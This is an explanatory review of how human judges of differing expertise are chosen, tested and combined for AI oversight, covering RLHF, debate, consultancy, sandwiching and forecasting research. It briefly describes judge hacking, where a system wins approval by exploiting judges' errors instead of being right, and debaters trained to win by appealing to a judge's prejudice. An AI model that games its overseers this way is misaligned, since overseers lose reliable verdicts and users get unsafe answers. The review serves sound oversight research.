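# Choosing and combining human judges of differing expertise for AI oversight

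## Why it matters who the human judge is

Developers train and test AI systems partly on the verdicts of judges, the people who rate, compare or rule on a system's output. An AI system that does the same job is called an AI judge. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), find human judgments at every stage of the work: people curate the training data, state the preferences that a system learns from, audit the finished system and oversee it while it carries out tasks. They add that researchers have hardly examined the cognitive and social properties of these judgments. Anyone who runs an oversight programme therefore has to decide, with little research to go on, whom to ask, how many people to ask, what to ask them about, and how to combine their answers when they differ.

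Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot which painkiller he can use for a sore knee, and it produces two answers. One is friendly and well organised, recommending ibuprofen and giving tips on resting the joint. The other curtly tells him to take paracetamol, avoid ibuprofen because combining it with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding, and call the clinic if the pain lasts. The second answer is safer, but a judge who does not know about the interaction could easily prefer the first. How much harm this does depends on how the developers use the judgment.

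### How verdicts enter training and testing

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect many such verdicts and train a second model, the reward model, to predict how judges would rate an answer. They then adjust the chatbot until its answers score highly with the reward model. The judges never see most of the answers their verdicts shape. If enough of them choose the ibuprofen answer, the reward model learns whatever pattern explains the choice, perhaps a preference for friendly answers over curt ones, and applies it to questions about antibiotics and chest pain. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, point out that a system trained on human verdicts might have no standard of truth other than which answers people call best. This makes judge hacking possible, where a system wins a judge's approval by exploiting errors in judgment instead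 of being right.

The difficulty grows when the system has more knowledge than the people checking it. Research on supervising AI systems whose work judges cannot reliably check unaided is called scalable oversight. It has produced several oversight protocols, which are fixed procedures that judges follow, often with AI help, to decide whether an output is right or acceptable.

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. One system would defend ibuprofen and the other paracetamol, each replying to the other, and the developers would train both simply to win. Irving and Askell hypothesize that when both sides play as well as possible, the winning answers are true and useful. A lay judge could not have thought of the warfarin interaction, but can look it up once a debater points to the warning on the ibuprofen leaflet. The judge needs something like this to check.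 Irving and Askell remark that it would be useless to debate the result of a coin flip that only the debaters saw.

The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer the experimenters assign, which may be right or wrong, and the judge may question the system before deciding. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses consultancy as a stand-in for RLHF.

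Testing any of these protocols requires judges who know less than the AI system and someone else who knows enough to mark the result. Ajeya Cotra proposed such a setup, called sandwiching, in 2021, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) worked it out in detail. The researchers choose a task on which the model is already more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who assess how well they did only at the end. In a medical example that the paper borrows from Cotra, a language model has absorbed a great deal of good research along with debunked research and uninformed social media posts. People without clinical training must get it to give only appropriate advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature.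 Everybody would be in a similar position with a system more capable than any expert, except that in the experiment someone can still catch the mistakes.

### The single judge

Descriptions of these protocols mostly refer to "the human" or "the judge", in the singular. Sometimes this is a deliberate simplification. For example, Irving and Askell say they write about one person's values because that problem is already hard enough, and that the group case still matters.

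Theoretical work on debate goes further and models all the people a protocol might consult as a single "human oracle", which takes a question and returns an answer with some randomness in it. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that asking the oracle the same question enough times can overcome random errors, but that a protocol has to work around systematic errors by asking different questions. The post proposes assuming that the oracle errs on at most a small fraction of questions, without anyone knowing which, and letting one debater overwrite that fraction of the answers, so that an argument can win only if it survives the changes. A reader asked how anyone could check the size of the fraction, given that the questions of interest often have no answer key. Part of the reply was that teams with more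 expertise and more time can sometimes supply more accurate answers. Trying to estimate the oracle's error rate therefore brings back the question of which people it represents, which the model had set aside.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, also from AISI, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine the plan to have AI agents do much of the research on making later AI systems safe, with people checking the results. Oversight protocols would break a large question, such as whether the next system is secretly pursuing its own ends, into smaller ones that people can judge. One might be how relevant an experiment on a different model is to that system. Bowkis and colleagues directly criticise current protocols for assuming that "a single human can provide a clear and correct judgement" on each smaller question. They expect experts to go on disagreeing about some of them. Breaking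 the question up still helps as long as people judge each part more reliably than they would judge the whole, but they leave open how often that holds.

The painkiller question has the same two parts. Any pharmacology reference will settle whether ibuprofen interacts with warfarin, but two good pharmacists may well disagree about whether a chatbot should discuss doses at all with a patient on warfarin.

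Experimenters have mostly followed the theorists. Carro and colleagues observe that earlier debate experiments used one judge per debate. They are among the first to show the same debate to a panel, meaning two or more judges whose answers on the same item are combined. Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment had ten participants, five on each of two tasks, and the researchers left their qualification and training to the data-labelling company that hired them. That is reasonable for a proof of concept, but an overseer who depends on the verdicts would want to know how the company qualified and trained the participants.

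Bowkis and colleagues mention careful selection, training and structured discussion as ways to improve human judgment, but they expect these to fall short on the hardest research questions because human judgment is itself limited. On this view, the choice of judges is one part of a protocol, and choosing them well will not make the protocol work if it requires judgments that no person can make.

### Three ways in which judges differ

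Judges differ first in general accuracy. Some read more carefully than others, notice when an argument skips a step, and check a quotation before believing it. These habits help whether the topic is painkillers or contract law. The overseer can train or replace a judge who lacks them, or give that judge's verdicts less weight. If the judges' mistakes are random, they will also tend to cancel out when several people answer separately.

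Knowledge of the field is different, because care cannot make up for a missing fact. A careful logician who knows nothing about warfarin may still choose ibuprofen for a patient taking it, and adding more logicians who lack the same knowledge will not help. One remedy is routing, which means deciding which judge sees which item, so that a pharmacist gets this question. The other is to give the logician the missing fact, which debate is supposed to do. Irving and Askell cite medical malpractice as a case that needs both medical and legal expertise, and note that some questions require more specialisms than any one person has. They also warn against equating expertise with skill in judging, since political experts may forecast worse than non-experts. The ability to evaluate an argument, unlike expertise, could carry over to new fields.

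Judges also differ in their standards and beliefs. The two pharmacists above may agree on every fact about bleeding risk, yet one holds that a chatbot should only send such patients to a clinic, while the other thinks that refusing to answer drives people to worse sources. Training them in pharmacology will not resolve their disagreement, and a third pharmacist with a casting vote would only decide which view prevails this time. Somebody with the authority has to either choose the standard and write it into the instructions or keep the disagreement on record. Irving and Askell expect some disagreements about what is good to persist even among people who have reflected as fully as they can.

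Prior beliefs about facts are somewhat different because they can be wrong. Carro and colleagues give the example of a person who believes that supersonic airliners never existed, and is therefore more likely to accept a false claim about American policy towards them. They asked judges for their beliefs before the debate began and arranged the groups so that about half started right and half wrong. Without that step, an experimenter cannot tell whether the protocol corrected the judges or they already knew the answer. An overseer can do the same when putting a panel together.

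Random error, differing standards and gaps in knowledge look the same from the outside, because each can lead two judges to give different answers. An overseer who mistakes a dispute over standards for carelessness will retrain or dismiss people who did nothing wrong. Mistaking a gap in knowledge for random error is probably worse, because the obvious response is to add more judges with similar backgrounds, and their agreement will then look like confirmation.

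### Competence, test items and correlated errors

Telling these cases apart requires measuring each judge's competence, because a job title or a confident manner is at most a hint of it. Competence is the probability that a judge answers a given kind of item correctly, and it can vary from one kind to another. A pharmacist may be right nine times in ten about drug interactions but little better than chance about photographs of rashes.

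Overseers measure a judge's competence with test items, which are questions whose right answer they already know. Irving and Askell point out that people would want debate only for questions that have no other source of truth, so nobody can score the judge on them. They suggest starting in domains where the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not, then moving towards harder and more value-laden questions. The AISI post on systematic error adds that once debaters have learned to play well, the questions that reach people may look nothing like the ones people ordinarily meet. A judge with an excellent record on everyday medical queries could do badly on the unusual ones that a skilled debater steers towards.

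Correlated errors are mistakes that judges tend to make on the same items, so adding judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. If three lay judges have never heard of the warfarin interaction and all like a friendly tone, they are hardly more useful on this item than one. Judges who go wrong on different questions can correct each other. Bowkis and colleagues list biases shared by human reviewers as one reason why seemingly separate evidence can mislead when taken together, even if no single piece is wrong.

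### Debate as an amplifier

The strongest reason to care who the judge is comes from Irving and Askell's conjecture that debate acts as an amplifier, improving the verdicts of some judges and worsening those of others. Some judges will set aside a bias once someone points it out, or can check facts but do not know where to look. Honest debaters help these judges reach answers they could not reach alone. Other judges welcome whatever supports a prejudice and resist evidence against it. Debaters trained to win over such a judge may do best by appealing to the prejudice, which makes the verdicts worse than they would be without debate. If the conjecture is right, debate works only for judges above some threshold of ability.

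Irving and Askell call this "only intuition" and give reasons why it might fail. The region between clear success and clear failure could be very wide. The threshold could also vary so much from question to question that even strong judges fall below it on many of them. Irving and Askell also did not know whether people are above or below the threshold, if one exists.

In an informal trial by Irving and Askell, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, one of them lying, and the layperson present sided with the liar. The layperson had misunderstood the question, which the honest debater never noticed and so never corrected. In a second debate, on another question, Irving and Askell let the judge interrupt with questions throughout, and everyone who judged it identified the honest side. They do not offer these two anecdotes as data, but the first failure seems to have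 had as much to do with the format as with the judge's ability.

Later experiments have not found a clear threshold either. Carro and colleagues found that debate made human judges more accurate but some weaker AI judges less accurate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) found that extra rounds of argument helped a weakened AI judge more than a standard one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that the benefit depends on whether the critic is better than the AI judge at telling right answers from wrong, and whether the AI judge checks the critic's claims. If there is a threshold, it probably depends on the combination of judge and debaters rather than on the judge alone.

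Irving and Askell proposed looking for "superjudges", modeled on the "superforecasters" of the Good Judgment Project. In that project, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found amateurs who forecast world events better than their peers and many professionals, and who stayed accurate for years. Their success was linked to particular habits of thought, and it increased with practice and when the project put them in teams. Even brief training in probability made ordinary forecasters more accurate a year or two later. Irving and Askell hoped that similar research could find, train or assemble judges who would make honesty a debater's best strategy.

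They cautioned that this might not work. Comparing people's verdicts with those of other judges, people given more time, or known experts could help identify good judges, but such filters may not be reliable and can introduce their own bias. The main question is whether the skill transfers. If people who judge well in one field do no better than others in another, then good results on test items are weak evidence that they can judge the unfamiliar arguments of a highly capable system. Scale is another difficulty, since Irving and Askell thought that aligning a very advanced system might take thousands to tens of thousands of people and millions of short judgments, with the better judges receiving more weight or a supervisory role.

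### What AISI wants to know

AISI has since turned several of these ideas into research questions in its *Cognitive Science* agenda. The agenda is part of the Alignment Project, an international fund of over £15 million that made grants of £50,000 to £1 million in 2025. It describes a model that knows more about the task than its human raters, who may or may not say how confident they are and may have weaker AI systems to advise them.

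AISI asks whether developers could improve training by giving more weight to confident verdicts. A developer could discount the verdicts that a judge feels unsure about, so that a pharmacist's hesitant opinion on a rash counts for less than the same pharmacist's firm opinion on warfarin. Or the developer could discount every verdict from judges whose confidence is a poor guide to how often they are right. AISI also asks whether pooling several raters' verdicts, weighted by confidence, gives a better training signal than one rater does. Other questions are whether raters should discuss an item before rating it, and whether giving them more time to reflect is worth getting fewer ratings.

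All of these questions rest on an assumption stated in the agenda, that each output has a true quality that someone could in principle know, even if no one can see it at the time. This is reasonable for a question about how ibuprofen interacts with warfarin. It is much less clearly true for the two pharmacists who disagree about what a chatbot ought to tell a patient. Weighting their verdicts by confidence would mostly favor whichever of them feels more strongly.

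## Measuring how good each judge is

An overseer can measure a judge's accuracy with test items before relying on their verdicts. Testing takes more work than reading a CV, but experience and qualifications predict accuracy well in some fields and hardly at all in others, and a judge's own confidence is often a poor guide.

### Building the test

Test items should come from the same kind of work that the judge will do. For someone who will check a medical chatbot, that means real users' questions with the chatbot's own answers. A person who can state the interaction between warfarin and ibuprofen in an exam may still miss it in a friendly paragraph about sore knees. The items should also vary in difficulty. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) point out in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, a review of ways to find accurate forecasters, that a very easy question cannot separate a moderate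 performer from a strong one, though it may separate two weak ones.

The answer key needs checking too. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, studied a marketing agency's library of A/B tests, in which a business randomly shows each visitor one of two versions of a web page and measures which version does better. The library named a winner for each test, but when Dooskin recalculated the results, 148 of 336 winners had no statistically significant lead. An AI judge agreed with these doubtful labels more often than with the sound ones, probably because it had learned the same beliefs about good web design as the people who wrote them. Judges who share those beliefs will score higher against such a key than their accuracy warrants.

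### Which mistakes a judge makes

Suppose two judges each rule on 50 chatbot answers, 40 of them safe and 10 dangerous, and each judge gets 40 right. Their confusion matrices could still look like this:

| True answer | Judge A: "safe" | Judge A: "dangerous" | Judge B: "safe" | Judge B: "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (40) | 39 | 1 | 31 | 9 |
| Dangerous (10) | 9 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Both judges are 80% accurate, as is anyone who calls every answer safe without reading it. But judge A lets through nine of the ten dangerous answers, while judge B lets through only one and raises nine false alarms. Judge B is a much better choice for screening drug advice.

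Cohen's kappa shows part of this difference in a single number. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Judge A calls 96% of the answers safe, and 80% are actually safe, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.96 × 0.80 + 0.04 × 0.20, or 77.6%. Judge A's kappa is therefore 0.11, compared with 0.52 for judge B.

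Dooskin gives a real case in which accuracy misleads even more. A panel of AI judges voted unanimously on 33 A/B tests and was right on 25 of them, or 76%. But the new version of the page had won 31 of the 33, so always choosing the new version would have been right 94% of the time. The panel was wrong all six times it chose the old version and missed both of the old version's wins, which gave it a kappa of −0.10.

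Ten dangerous answers are too few to measure either judge precisely. Catching nine out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI uses experts to set standards for AI judges. The researchers deliberately include extra examples of rare categories. An overseer who does the same should read each row of the matrix separately, because overall accuracy on such a test will not match accuracy on live work.

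### How many test items are enough

A judge who gets 40 out of 50 right scores 80%, but luck affects the score on any test this short. The judge's true competence could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89% (the 95% interval by Wilson's method). For a second judge who gets 43 right, or 86%, the interval is about 74% to 93%. The two intervals overlap so much that the overseer cannot rank the judges.

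Giving both judges the same items helps because differences in difficulty cancel out and only the items on which they disagree matter. The strongest evidence for the second judge would be getting right everything the first did, plus three more items. Even then, if the two were equally good, all three disagreements would favor the same judge one time in four.

The confidence interval narrows with the square root of the number of items, so halving its width takes four times as many. A score of 80% gives an interval of about 74% to 85% on 200 items, and about 77% to 83% on 800. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 80% and 86%, an overseer would need about 600 items per judge if the judges see different ones, which is rarely worth the money. About 50 items per judge are enough to distinguish a judge who is right 60% of the time from one who is right 86% of the time. Short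 tests are therefore useful for removing weak judges, but they don't rank strong ones reliably.

The top scorer's result tends to overstate their competence, because picking the highest score also selects for luck. If 100 judges, each with a true accuracy of 80%, took a 50-item test, the best of them would probably score 92% or more by luck alone. The overseer should retest the top scorers on fresh items before giving them extra weight.

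### Confidence, consistency and decline

Judges can also state how likely they think each verdict is to be right. The overseer then groups the verdicts by stated confidence and checks, for example, whether the ones marked 80% are right about 80% of the time. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, did this with tens of thousands of predictions about world events. The forecasters were somewhat overconfident but good overall. They did worst when they claimed complete certainty, and when they said they were 100% sure early in the life of a question, they were right only about 70% of the time.

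A judge who is 80% confident in every verdict and right on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but their confidence doesn't help the overseer choose which verdicts to double-check. A useful judge is also more confident in the verdicts that are more likely to be right. Mellers and colleagues call this "resolution", and it accounted for much of their best forecasters' advantage.

The overseer can measure a judge's consistency by repeating some items a few weeks later in a different order. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), describe a study by Lewis Goldberg that shows how much inconsistency can reduce accuracy. Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from personality test scores, and fitted a statistical model to each clinician's judgments. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they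 were based on, although each model only applied its clinician's own rule the same way every time.

A consistent judge can still be wrong. Dooskin compared that AI panel's unanimous verdicts with an earlier run, and all 31 that appeared in both runs were the same, even though the panel had shown no skill at picking winners.

Judges get tired or learn to skim, so a test at recruitment is not enough. The overseer should also mix test items into live work without labeling them as tests. If a judge rates 200 answers a week and 10 of them are test items, the overseer has 50 test results every five weeks, and could flag for review any judge who gets 37 or fewer right. Each check would have a better than three in four chance of catching a judge whose accuracy had fallen from 86% to 70%, and a less than one in fifty chance of flagging a judge who was still at 86%. Over ten checks, however, about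 one in six steady judges would be flagged at least once, so a flag should lead to more testing, not dismissal.

The items also become less useful as judges come to recognise them. Goldfarb and colleagues aim to keep 65% of their test sets for AI models fixed, to allow comparison over time, and replace the rest as the field changes. The same compromise would work for testing judges.

### Credentials and performance

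Dooskin also tested 15 people who predict A/B results for a living, each with at least two years' experience of running such tests. They looked at 50 pairs of web pages and predicted which version had won. All 50 results were statistically significant. The old version had won 25 and the new version the other 25, and each appeared equally often on each side of the display. Dooskin excluded anyone who had studied the agency's library. Dooskin also left out answers on tests that a participant recognised, which left 740 of a possible 750 answers.

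The practitioners were right 48.5% of the time, which is about chance. Their high-confidence predictions did no better, at 49.3%. A majority vote of all fifteen was right on 24 out of 50. Voting did not help because the practitioners tended to make the same mistakes. Agreement between pairs of practitioners averaged a kappa of 0.53, while their agreement with the real outcomes had a kappa of −0.03. Dooskin calculates that the fifteen were equivalent to about 1.8 independent judges.

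One reason for caution is that Dooskin's company, Squoosh, sells an AI product that predicts A/B results. The paper also labels the human result exploratory, and with only 50 items, the true accuracy of the majority vote could be anywhere from about 35% to 61%. The choice of items probably matters too. New versions had won about 80% of the significant tests in the library, presumably because designers build versions they expect to win. A practitioner who always favoured the page that followed current best practice might therefore do well on the whole library but would score about 50% on a set balanced in this way. The practitioners clearly could not pick out the new designs that would fail. Practitioners also did poorly in an earlier survey by the experimentation specialist Ron Kohavi, which Dooskin cites. More than 200 of them predicted the results of eight real tests. They averaged 2.3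 right, and none reached the six needed for a prize.

Credentials are weak predictors of accuracy in forecasting too. Atanasov and Himmelstein collected 89 correlations between forecasters' accuracy and possible predictors of it. Level of education correlated with accuracy at between 0.03 and 0.13. For scientists' h-index, which reflects how much they publish and how often others cite their work, the correlations were 0 and 0.15. Tests of political knowledge did slightly better, at 0.10 to 0.20. Experts' own ratings of how relevant their expertise was correlated with accuracy at 0.09, and self-reported expertise did not help judges in an experiment with detective stories either. Past accuracy was a much better predictor. In one study of 515 forecasters, accuracy on half of the questions correlated at 0.75 with accuracy on the other half, although the correlation was between 0.30 and 0.54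 in several other studies.

### Where expertise can be trusted

Expertise can still be real. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting faulty intuitions, and Klein had studied the skill of firefighters and nurses, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with rapid, clear feedback.

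Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. They used signs they could not at first describe, a few of which were not in the medical literature. Long-range political forecasting fails the first condition. Experts in Philip Tetlock's 15-year study were no more accurate than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein conclude that such forecasting is impossible.

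Kahneman and Klein also report a 1992 review in which the psychologist James Shanteau sorted professions by how well their experts performed. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, accountants and insurance analysts did well. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts did badly. Shanteau found that experts did better when outcomes were predictable, feedback was good and the thing being judged did not change. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were expert at some parts of their job and not at others. An auditor may be excellent at assessing unpaid invoices but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein believe that such patchy expertise is normal, and that both professionals and onlookers find it hard to see where it ends. This is a good reason to test a judge separately on each kind of item.

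A/B testers seem to get plenty of feedback, since every test ends with a result, but they probably lack a regular environment. When Dooskin tried to predict each result from how often the same kind of change had won elsewhere in the library, the kappa was 0.015, so there is hardly any pattern for testers to learn through practice.

People who rate AI output often don't find out whether their judgments were right, even in subjects regular enough to learn. Drug interactions are one such subject, but a judge who approves a bad answer about ibuprofen isn't told if the patient ends up in hospital. Years of rating chatbot answers may therefore teach a judge very little. Giving judges the correct answers to test items soon after they respond would supply some of the missing feedback, though the overseer could not then reuse those items.

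### Choosing judges by their record

The best-known attempt to select people on performance is the Good Judgment Project, which entered a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Mellers and colleagues describe the first two years, from 2011 to 2013. The project began with 2,246 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and randomly assigned them to different kinds of training and teamwork. Participants put probabilities on events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office by a given date, and could update them until the question closed. The results are based on 199 questions.

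The project scored each forecast with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes are penalized heavily. For a question with two outcomes, a forecaster who gives 90% to an event scores 0.02 if it happens (0.1² + 0.1²) and 1.62 if it does not (0.9² + 0.9²).

After the first year, the project named the 60 best forecasters, about 2% of the total, superforecasters and put them in five teams of 12. In the second year they beat every other group by a wide margin. On questions that stayed open for at least a month, the superforecasters' average score went from 0.25 in the first week to 0.07 in the last, where lower is better. Ordinary teams trained in probability went from 0.40 to 0.16. Untrained people working alone went from 0.46 to 0.26, so they were about as accurate in the last week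 as the superforecasters were in the first.

Mellers and colleagues found no sign that the superforecasters fell back towards the average, as they would have if their high rankings had been due to luck. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports some falling back, with about 70% keeping their status from one year to the next. Under both accounts, the first-year results had identified real skill. It is harder to say how much of the superforecasters' later success came from selection, because they also got able teammates and a flattering title, and they worked much harder, making 7.8 predictions per question against 1.6 in ordinary teams. The project had no comparison group of top performers who worked alone.

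The main drawback for an overseer is that a record like this takes time to build. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* offers a one-hour alternative, which it reports explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy. Sensitivity to base rates and skill at updating on evidence predicted accuracy even after controlling for general intelligence. Screening can also carry over from a test to real work in other fields, although the gains may be smaller. In *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, choosing people by their screening scores produced modest gains on a realistic face-matching task, and pooling their answers added more.

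People with a good general forecasting record can sometimes predict as well as specialists in the field. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares superforecasters with specialists on 38 questions about subjects such as AI and climate that both groups answered in 2022. By mid-2025 the two groups had done equally well, and much better than educated members of the public. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, so choosing between them would not have removed that error.

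### Agreement as a substitute for an answer key

For many of the questions that matter most in oversight, nobody has an answer key. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, show that an overseer can still get evidence of each judge's accuracy by counting how often that judge agrees with the others. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no, errors are independent, and a colleague is right 70% of the time. A judge who is right 80% of the time will agree with the colleague on 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of items, because they agree when both are right and when both are wrong. A judge who is right 60% of the time will agree on only 54%. The better judge also agrees more often when the overseer averages over many colleagues, as long as those colleagues are right more than half the time on average.

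Kurvers and colleagues tested whether people who agree more with others are also more accurate, using decisions with known answers. The rank correlation between agreement and accuracy was 0.56 for 101 radiologists reading mammograms, 0.83 for 40 dermatologists diagnosing skin lesions, and 0.84 both for 90 forecasters and for 99 people guessing which of two cities was larger. Good performers made similar decisions, while poor performers made many different mistakes. About 20 to 30 decisions per person were enough to identify the better performers. In a later experiment that Atanasov and Himmelstein describe, the correlation between agreement on one set of questions and accuracy on another was lower, at about 0.44. Agreement was also slightly more useful for identifying weak forecasters than for identifying the best ones.

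Rating judges by how often they agree with their colleagues fails when the colleagues are usually wrong. If the colleagues are right only 40% of the time, the 80% judge agrees with them 44% of the time and the 60% judge 48%, so the worse judge looks better. Kurvers and colleagues found that even in a generally accurate group, agreement did not predict accuracy on the items that most people got wrong. They also warn that the method can fail when some subgroups share more errors than others. If a pharmacist sat on a panel of lay judges who all preferred the friendly ibuprofen answer, the pharmacist would be the only one who was right and would have the lowest agreement on that item. Among the A/B practitioners, agreement would mostly have measured how closely each one followed the trade's shared beliefs.

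An overseer should therefore measure judges by their agreement only with some independent reason to think that most of them are usually right, perhaps from a small set of test items. Statistical models extend this use of agreement by estimating each judge's reliability from the pattern of answers.

### Screening a panel of experts

Goldfarb and colleagues describe how Forum AI screens experts for subjects where many cases have no agreed answer, such as whether a chatbot's account of a political dispute is neutral. The company looks for people whose work exposes their conclusions to challenge, such as analysts, investigators and scholars. Before joining a panel, every candidate works through some cases that the company has already scored and some that are ambiguous. The assessors look at how thorough and disciplined the candidate's reasoning is, and do not require the answers to match their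 own. Forum AI also chooses panels that span different professional and political backgrounds, so that the standards do not reflect one faction's preferences.

Grading judges on their reasoning makes sense for ambiguous cases, where grading them on whether their answers match the company's would select people who think like the company. Reasoning is less convincing as the only criterion when a case has a clear answer. The A/B practitioners could probably have given orderly reasons for their predictions, and the problem became visible only when their right answers were counted. An overseer could easily record both the quality of a judge's reasoning and the number of right answers.

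As a second check after recruitment, two experts who did not write the standards label the same responses without seeing each other's labels. The company aims for a score of at least 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that, like kappa, corrects for chance. On new items, the experts reached 0.83 for classifying types of source and 0.72 for neutrality, but only 0.65 for the direction of political lean. When agreement is too low, senior experts look for ambiguous instructions and revise them.

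Agreement between experts shows whether they can apply a standard in the same way, but not whether the standard is right. In Dooskin's experiments, AI judges with different models or prompts agreed with each other at kappas of 0.74 to 0.88, but with the actual results at only about 0.2. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that consensus is not the same as truth and that an equally qualified panel might have set different standards. They plan to test this with different combinations of experts.

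## Experts, or non-experts with AI help

Specialists are expensive and scarce, so it would help overseers a great deal if an ordinary person with an AI assistant could judge as well as a pharmacist or a lawyer. Researchers have tested this mainly with multiple-choice questions, which make errors easy to count. Most of the well-known results are from 2022 to 2024 and used models far weaker than today's, and later work has changed the interpretation of several results.

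### The first sandwiching experiment

Bowman and colleagues simplified Ajeya Cotra's sandwiching design in their 2022 experiment. Participants could only chat with the model, not train it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts.

The questions came from two collections, MMLU and QuALITY, and had four options each. MMLU draws on practice exams for school, university and professional students, so many of its questions need specialist knowledge. QuALITY asks about short stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants could see the story for only five minutes, so they had to rely on the model to find the relevant passages. Each person answered 100 questions with the model and a different 100 without it.

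| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, answering directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, reasoning step by step | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

With the model's help, participants closed more than half of the gap between their unaided scores and the expert scores. But the expert scores are a weak standard. The 90% for MMLU is what the benchmark's creators thought a committee of experts might reach, and the "experts" on QuALITY were people who had time to read the story. Neither figure measures how a single specialist would have done on the same questions.

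The table covers eight of the ten participants. Bowman and colleagues left out one person from each group for doing too well without the model, scoring 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY. They thought one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading, although they could not fully rule out cheating. Leaving them out suited the experiment, but an overseer would want to hire them, because each scored higher alone than four assisted colleagues voting together. With only 100 questions, the lead could be luck, but testing ten people to find one like this costs very little.

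The model also made people more confident, raising their average confidence on MMLU from 54% to 80%, slightly more than their accuracy justified. When the combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right 88% of the time on QuALITY and only 81% on MMLU. Participants sometimes accepted a false claim because it sounded plausible and they couldn't check it.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

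Bowman and colleagues gave some of the credit to the strategies that participants described, such as cross-examining the model or asking it for one fact at a time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, checked this against the transcripts. If questioning the model helped, one might expect longer conversations to produce better answers, but on MMLU participants took an average of 4.5 turns on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. They did best when they didn't consult the model at all. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

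Recchia and colleagues suggest that a much simpler strategy may explain part of the improvement. People could answer the question themselves when they know the answer and otherwise accept what the model says, which takes no skill at catching the model's mistakes.

As a rough calculation, suppose the participants knew the answers to 43% of the MMLU questions and guessed among the four options on the rest. They would score 57% alone, as they did. If they instead took the model's answer on the rest, and it was right on 57% of those questions, they would score about 75%, which is what Bowman and colleagues observed. This probably overestimates the score from relying on the model's answers, because questions that stump people are likely to be harder for the model too, so skilful questioning may have contributed something. Longer conversations might also just reflect harder questions.

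The QuALITY transcripts showed no link between the length of a conversation and the accuracy of the answer. The same calculation predicts a score of 72% on QuALITY, below the 77% participants scored. Few people can know the answer to a question about a story they haven't read, so participants had less to gain from relying on their own knowledge. Several instead used the model as a search tool, asking it for a quotation and then finding the passage in the story. This is real oversight, but it requires a text the judge can check against.

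Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias*, a longer version of the same paper, that the benefit of knowing things the model doesn't will also shrink as models improve. In the MMLU example, the team scored 18 points more than the model alone. If the model's accuracy rose to 90% and the participants knew no more than before, the team would score 94%, a gain of only 4 points. The participants would add nothing if the model knew everything they knew.

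### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, with questions that participants probably could not answer from memory. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI model chose the right one 75% of the time.

In the first experiment, 192 participants each answered four questions after chatting freely with the model. Half only chatted, and they were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone. The other half also saw the model's arguments for both answers and were right 73% of the time, not significantly different from the model. According to the longer version of the paper, seeing both sides did improve accuracy on the questions the model got wrong.

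The main experiment gave people a better chance. Its 106 participants were UK freelancers who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were usually but not always right. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. Half of them also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

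The participants with this guidance were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Each participant did about 16 hours of research, but accepting every answer from GPT-4 without doing any research would have scored 75%.

The research had some effect, since participants moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. But on average they became more confident in the answer in both cases. Many said they took it to be correct because they had found nothing to contradict it. Someone who checks the ibuprofen recommendation by searching for treatments for knee pain could make the same mistake, since many pages recommend ibuprofen and few of them will be about patients on warfarin.

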